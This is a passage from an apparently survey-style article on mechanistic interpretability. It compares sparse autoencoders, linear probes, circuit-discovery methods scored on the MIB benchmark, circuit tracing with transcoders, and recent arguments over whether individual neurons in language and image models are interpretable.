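Smith and colleagues also found a problem with the usual interpretability scores. Researchers often score each latent's description and average the results. If 99 latents have perfect descriptions but each fires on only one token in a thousand, while one uninterpretable latent fires on every token, the average score is 99%. Yet the uninterpretable latent accounts for 1,000 of every 1,099 firings, so a score weighted by frequency is only 9%. The team recommends reporting both scores, and found that a change to the sparsity penalty removed most of the very frequent latents but made reconstruction slightly worse.

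### Finding what nobody was looking for

Defenders of SAEs can reply that detection and steering tests start with a concept somebody has already named. A supervised method trained on labelled examples of that concept should outperform an SAE. Because an SAE needs no labels, its main use may be to help researchers find concepts they hadn't thought of.

In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. A linear probe could have used this difference without anyone noticing, and Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have found it with linear probes alone unless they had read through the data. They corrected the dataset before the final comparison. The probe outperformed the SAEs in that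 comparison, but it had benefited from the correction that the SAEs made possible.

Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single SAE latent predicted grammaticality about as accurately as the dataset's own labels, because so many of the labels were wrong. However, they could get comparable insights without an SAE, for example by running a trained linear probe over ordinary text and reading the passages it scored highest.

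These cases are real discoveries, but mostly about datasets. As Smith and colleagues point out, one could inspect the data with an SAE from a different model, since the question marks are in the text. They also mention early signs that SAEs can help people audit models and suggest hypotheses. They are keeping SAEs as a tool but giving research on them a lower priority. The reply is a good reason not to dismiss SAEs because of the detection results. To show that SAEs are better than the alternatives at discovery, researchers would have to hide something in a model and compare how often people find it with and without an SAE, much as Räuker and colleagues proposed in 2022.

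### How MIB scores a circuit

Circuit methods have done better, though they are judged by a different standard. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), Mueller and colleagues compared methods on GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, along with a small model they trained to contain a known circuit. They used two tasks familiar from earlier work, indirect object identification (IOI) and arithmetic, and chose two more because circuit researchers had hardly studied them: simple multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

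Each prompt comes with a fixed contrasting prompt, and everything outside the circuit gets its activation from that prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ is

$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the two prompts' answers, $\mathcal{N}$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched. Suppose the difference is +4 for the full model and −4 with everything patched. A circuit that leaves out the heads working against the right answer might reach +5, which gives a faithfulness of 9/8, or 1.125.

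Because researchers disagree about whether such a circuit is better than one that matches the model exactly, Mueller and colleagues use two scores. If $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the circuit a method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the model's edges, then

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk$$

The extra 0.125 improves the circuit performance ratio (CPR) but worsens the circuit–model distance (CMD). CPR, where higher is better, is the score to use when looking for the parts of the model that help with the task. When the aim is to capture everything the model does, including what hurts its performance, the relevant score is CMD, which should be close to zero. Both scores cover many circuit sizes, so a method can't score well just because one size happens to favour it.

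The table gives some of the CMD scores, where lower is better. A dash means the method took too much time or memory on that model.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Gemma, IOI | Llama, harder ARC questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending the two prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
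| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients on whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

EAP-IG did best on average by both measures, although plain EAP beat it on the harder science questions. Methods that select whole components did badly, partly because each component they include adds all its edges to the circuit.

Patching every edge did surprisingly poorly on Qwen, even though the other methods only approximate it. In the model with a known circuit, it ranked the true edges worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores and 0.81 for the best gradient method. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for patching because it is slow, which may explain some of the poor performance. Patching also measures one edge at a time, so even exact scores can be a poor guide to which edges together make a good circuit.

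The scoring gives most weight to large circuits because it integrates over the share of edges on a linear scale. Circuits with 20% to 100% of the edges make up 80% of the range, and circuits with under 1% make up almost none of it. A method whose circuits recover nothing with half the edges and everything with all of them would score about 0.75, roughly what random circuits scored. MIB is good evidence that the gradient methods rank edges sensibly, but it gives much less information about circuits small enough for people to read.

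### Locating a variable

MIB's other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a chosen variable. One hypothesis is that a model answers a multiple-choice question by computing the position of the right answer and then looking up its letter. Another is that a model stores whether to carry a one when it adds numbers.

The next table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answer when researchers swapped in the variable's value from another prompt. The percentages are averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

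| Method | Answer letter, ARC | Answer position, ARC | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| Single dimensions of the activation | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 84 (100) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) |
| SAE latents | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |

DAS, which learns its directions from the hypothesis, did best overall. SAE latents did no better than the plain dimensions of the activation, and on the science questions they did clearly worse. Bad labels can't explain the SAE results, because Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to choose the most suitable latents. The results count against the claim that SAEs offer better units for causal analysis, but only for publicly available dictionaries and variables that people specified in advance.

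Every method scores poorly on the carry variable. The methods may have missed it, or the model may not have one. Llama-3.1-8B adds with circular features, as Feucht and colleagues found, so it may not carry the one as people do in written addition. The reliability of the benchmark's rankings therefore depends on how accurately its hypotheses describe the models.

### Circuit tracing

MIB's circuits consist of heads, blocks and the connections between them. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, builds circuits from learned features instead. Researchers replace the feedforward blocks with transcoders, run the model on one prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and keep the strongest connections. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the result as a directed graph that explains how each feature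 and output arose. They built an open library for the method because the tools for finding, displaying and checking such graphs were complicated and scattered.

Traced graphs address one weakness of the IOI circuit, which is that it leaves out the feedforward blocks. A traced graph can include an intermediate step, such as "Texas" between a city and the capital of its state.

However, the graph describes the substitute, and whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce goes into unexplained error nodes. Researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed while they trace, so the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended there. On the Dursley sentence, it could show "urs" moving from its earlier position to the final "D", but it would omit the match between query and key that makes the induction circuit work. Each graph covers only one prompt, so researchers have to compare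 many graphs to find a general mechanism.

Transcoders may not always be necessary for tracing circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary feedforward neurons give descriptions as sparse as SAEs do. They used gradients to trace circuits directly through the neurons. About 100 neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement, and they also applied the method to the city, state and capital task from Anthropic's work. If this holds widely, researchers can trace circuits without training a substitute model or introducing its errors.

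In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's own team now gives less priority to decomposing models completely, the goal behind circuit tracing, and more to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey's reasons include recent model misbehaviour that needs investigating and models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. These reasons make the safety work more urgent, but they don't show that circuit tracing failed.

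### Are neurons so hard to read?

The surveys gave SAEs a central place because they accepted that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. The famous examples of such neurons came from *Zoom In* (2020), but Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who co-wrote that paper, now rejects this view. His informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence.

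InceptionV1, the image model in *Zoom In*, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, these smaller versions should have mixed concepts the most. Cammarata also returned to the car feature that seemed to spread into dog neurons, and found that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out.

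The evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so it is unclear from this comparison which of them accounts for the difference.

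The results also depend on what counts as a single function. One neuron came to detect "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts such patterns as related. Someone who saw only the first and last might call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages change with the threshold and with how many weak activations are included.

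Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this less subjectively in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with a router and experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The 95% comes from an easy comparison with random text, and the simulation test was more demanding. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

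*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), extended the switching-off test to 23 models. With the same 2.9% limit, the share of neurons a model needs for each token fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number it needs rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if every neuron had one clear job, a full account of a single prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model could involve hundreds of thousands of them. This is a reason to doubt that clean neurons make a network easy to understand. Testing the 90% figure would take a separate study of what the neurons do.

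### What the neurons write

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, related work that Anthropic published in November 2026, examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. Each feedforward neuron adds a fixed vector scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool for reading the concepts at a model's intermediate layers. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving neuron outputs to other layers.

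One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the Gospel writer John. Judged by the prompts that make it fire, it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The neuron still responds to two unrelated subjects, so it remains polysemantic in the sense used in *Zoom In*. But a neuron's effect on the model's answer may be simple even when the list of texts that activate it is not. The 1% figure depends on the J-lens, which could miss a second concept. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some token positions corrupts the average this lens uses, and they have built an improved version.

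Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are still spread across many neurons, since making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

None of this rules out superposition in the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 feedforward neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in total, and they all write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of their output vectors can be at right angles to one another. Unless the great majority of neurons write the same few things, their outputs have to overlap, just as five features overlapped in the two dimensions of the toy model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there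 is much more need for compression, but not in the feedforward neurons, where it would cause too much interference. Another reason Linsefors gives is that the weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active feedforward subcomponents than there are neurons.

Cammarata's essay contradicts superposition as an explanation of InceptionV1, the case that made the idea popular. Shone and Dunlap's results contradict only the inference usually drawn from superposition, that single neurons must be unreadable. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the residual stream therefore still has mixed features to separate, but feedforward neurons may be mostly readable without one.

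Readable neurons aren't necessarily better tools either. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a companion piece from Anthropic, reports that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is also how SAEs had fared at DeepMind.
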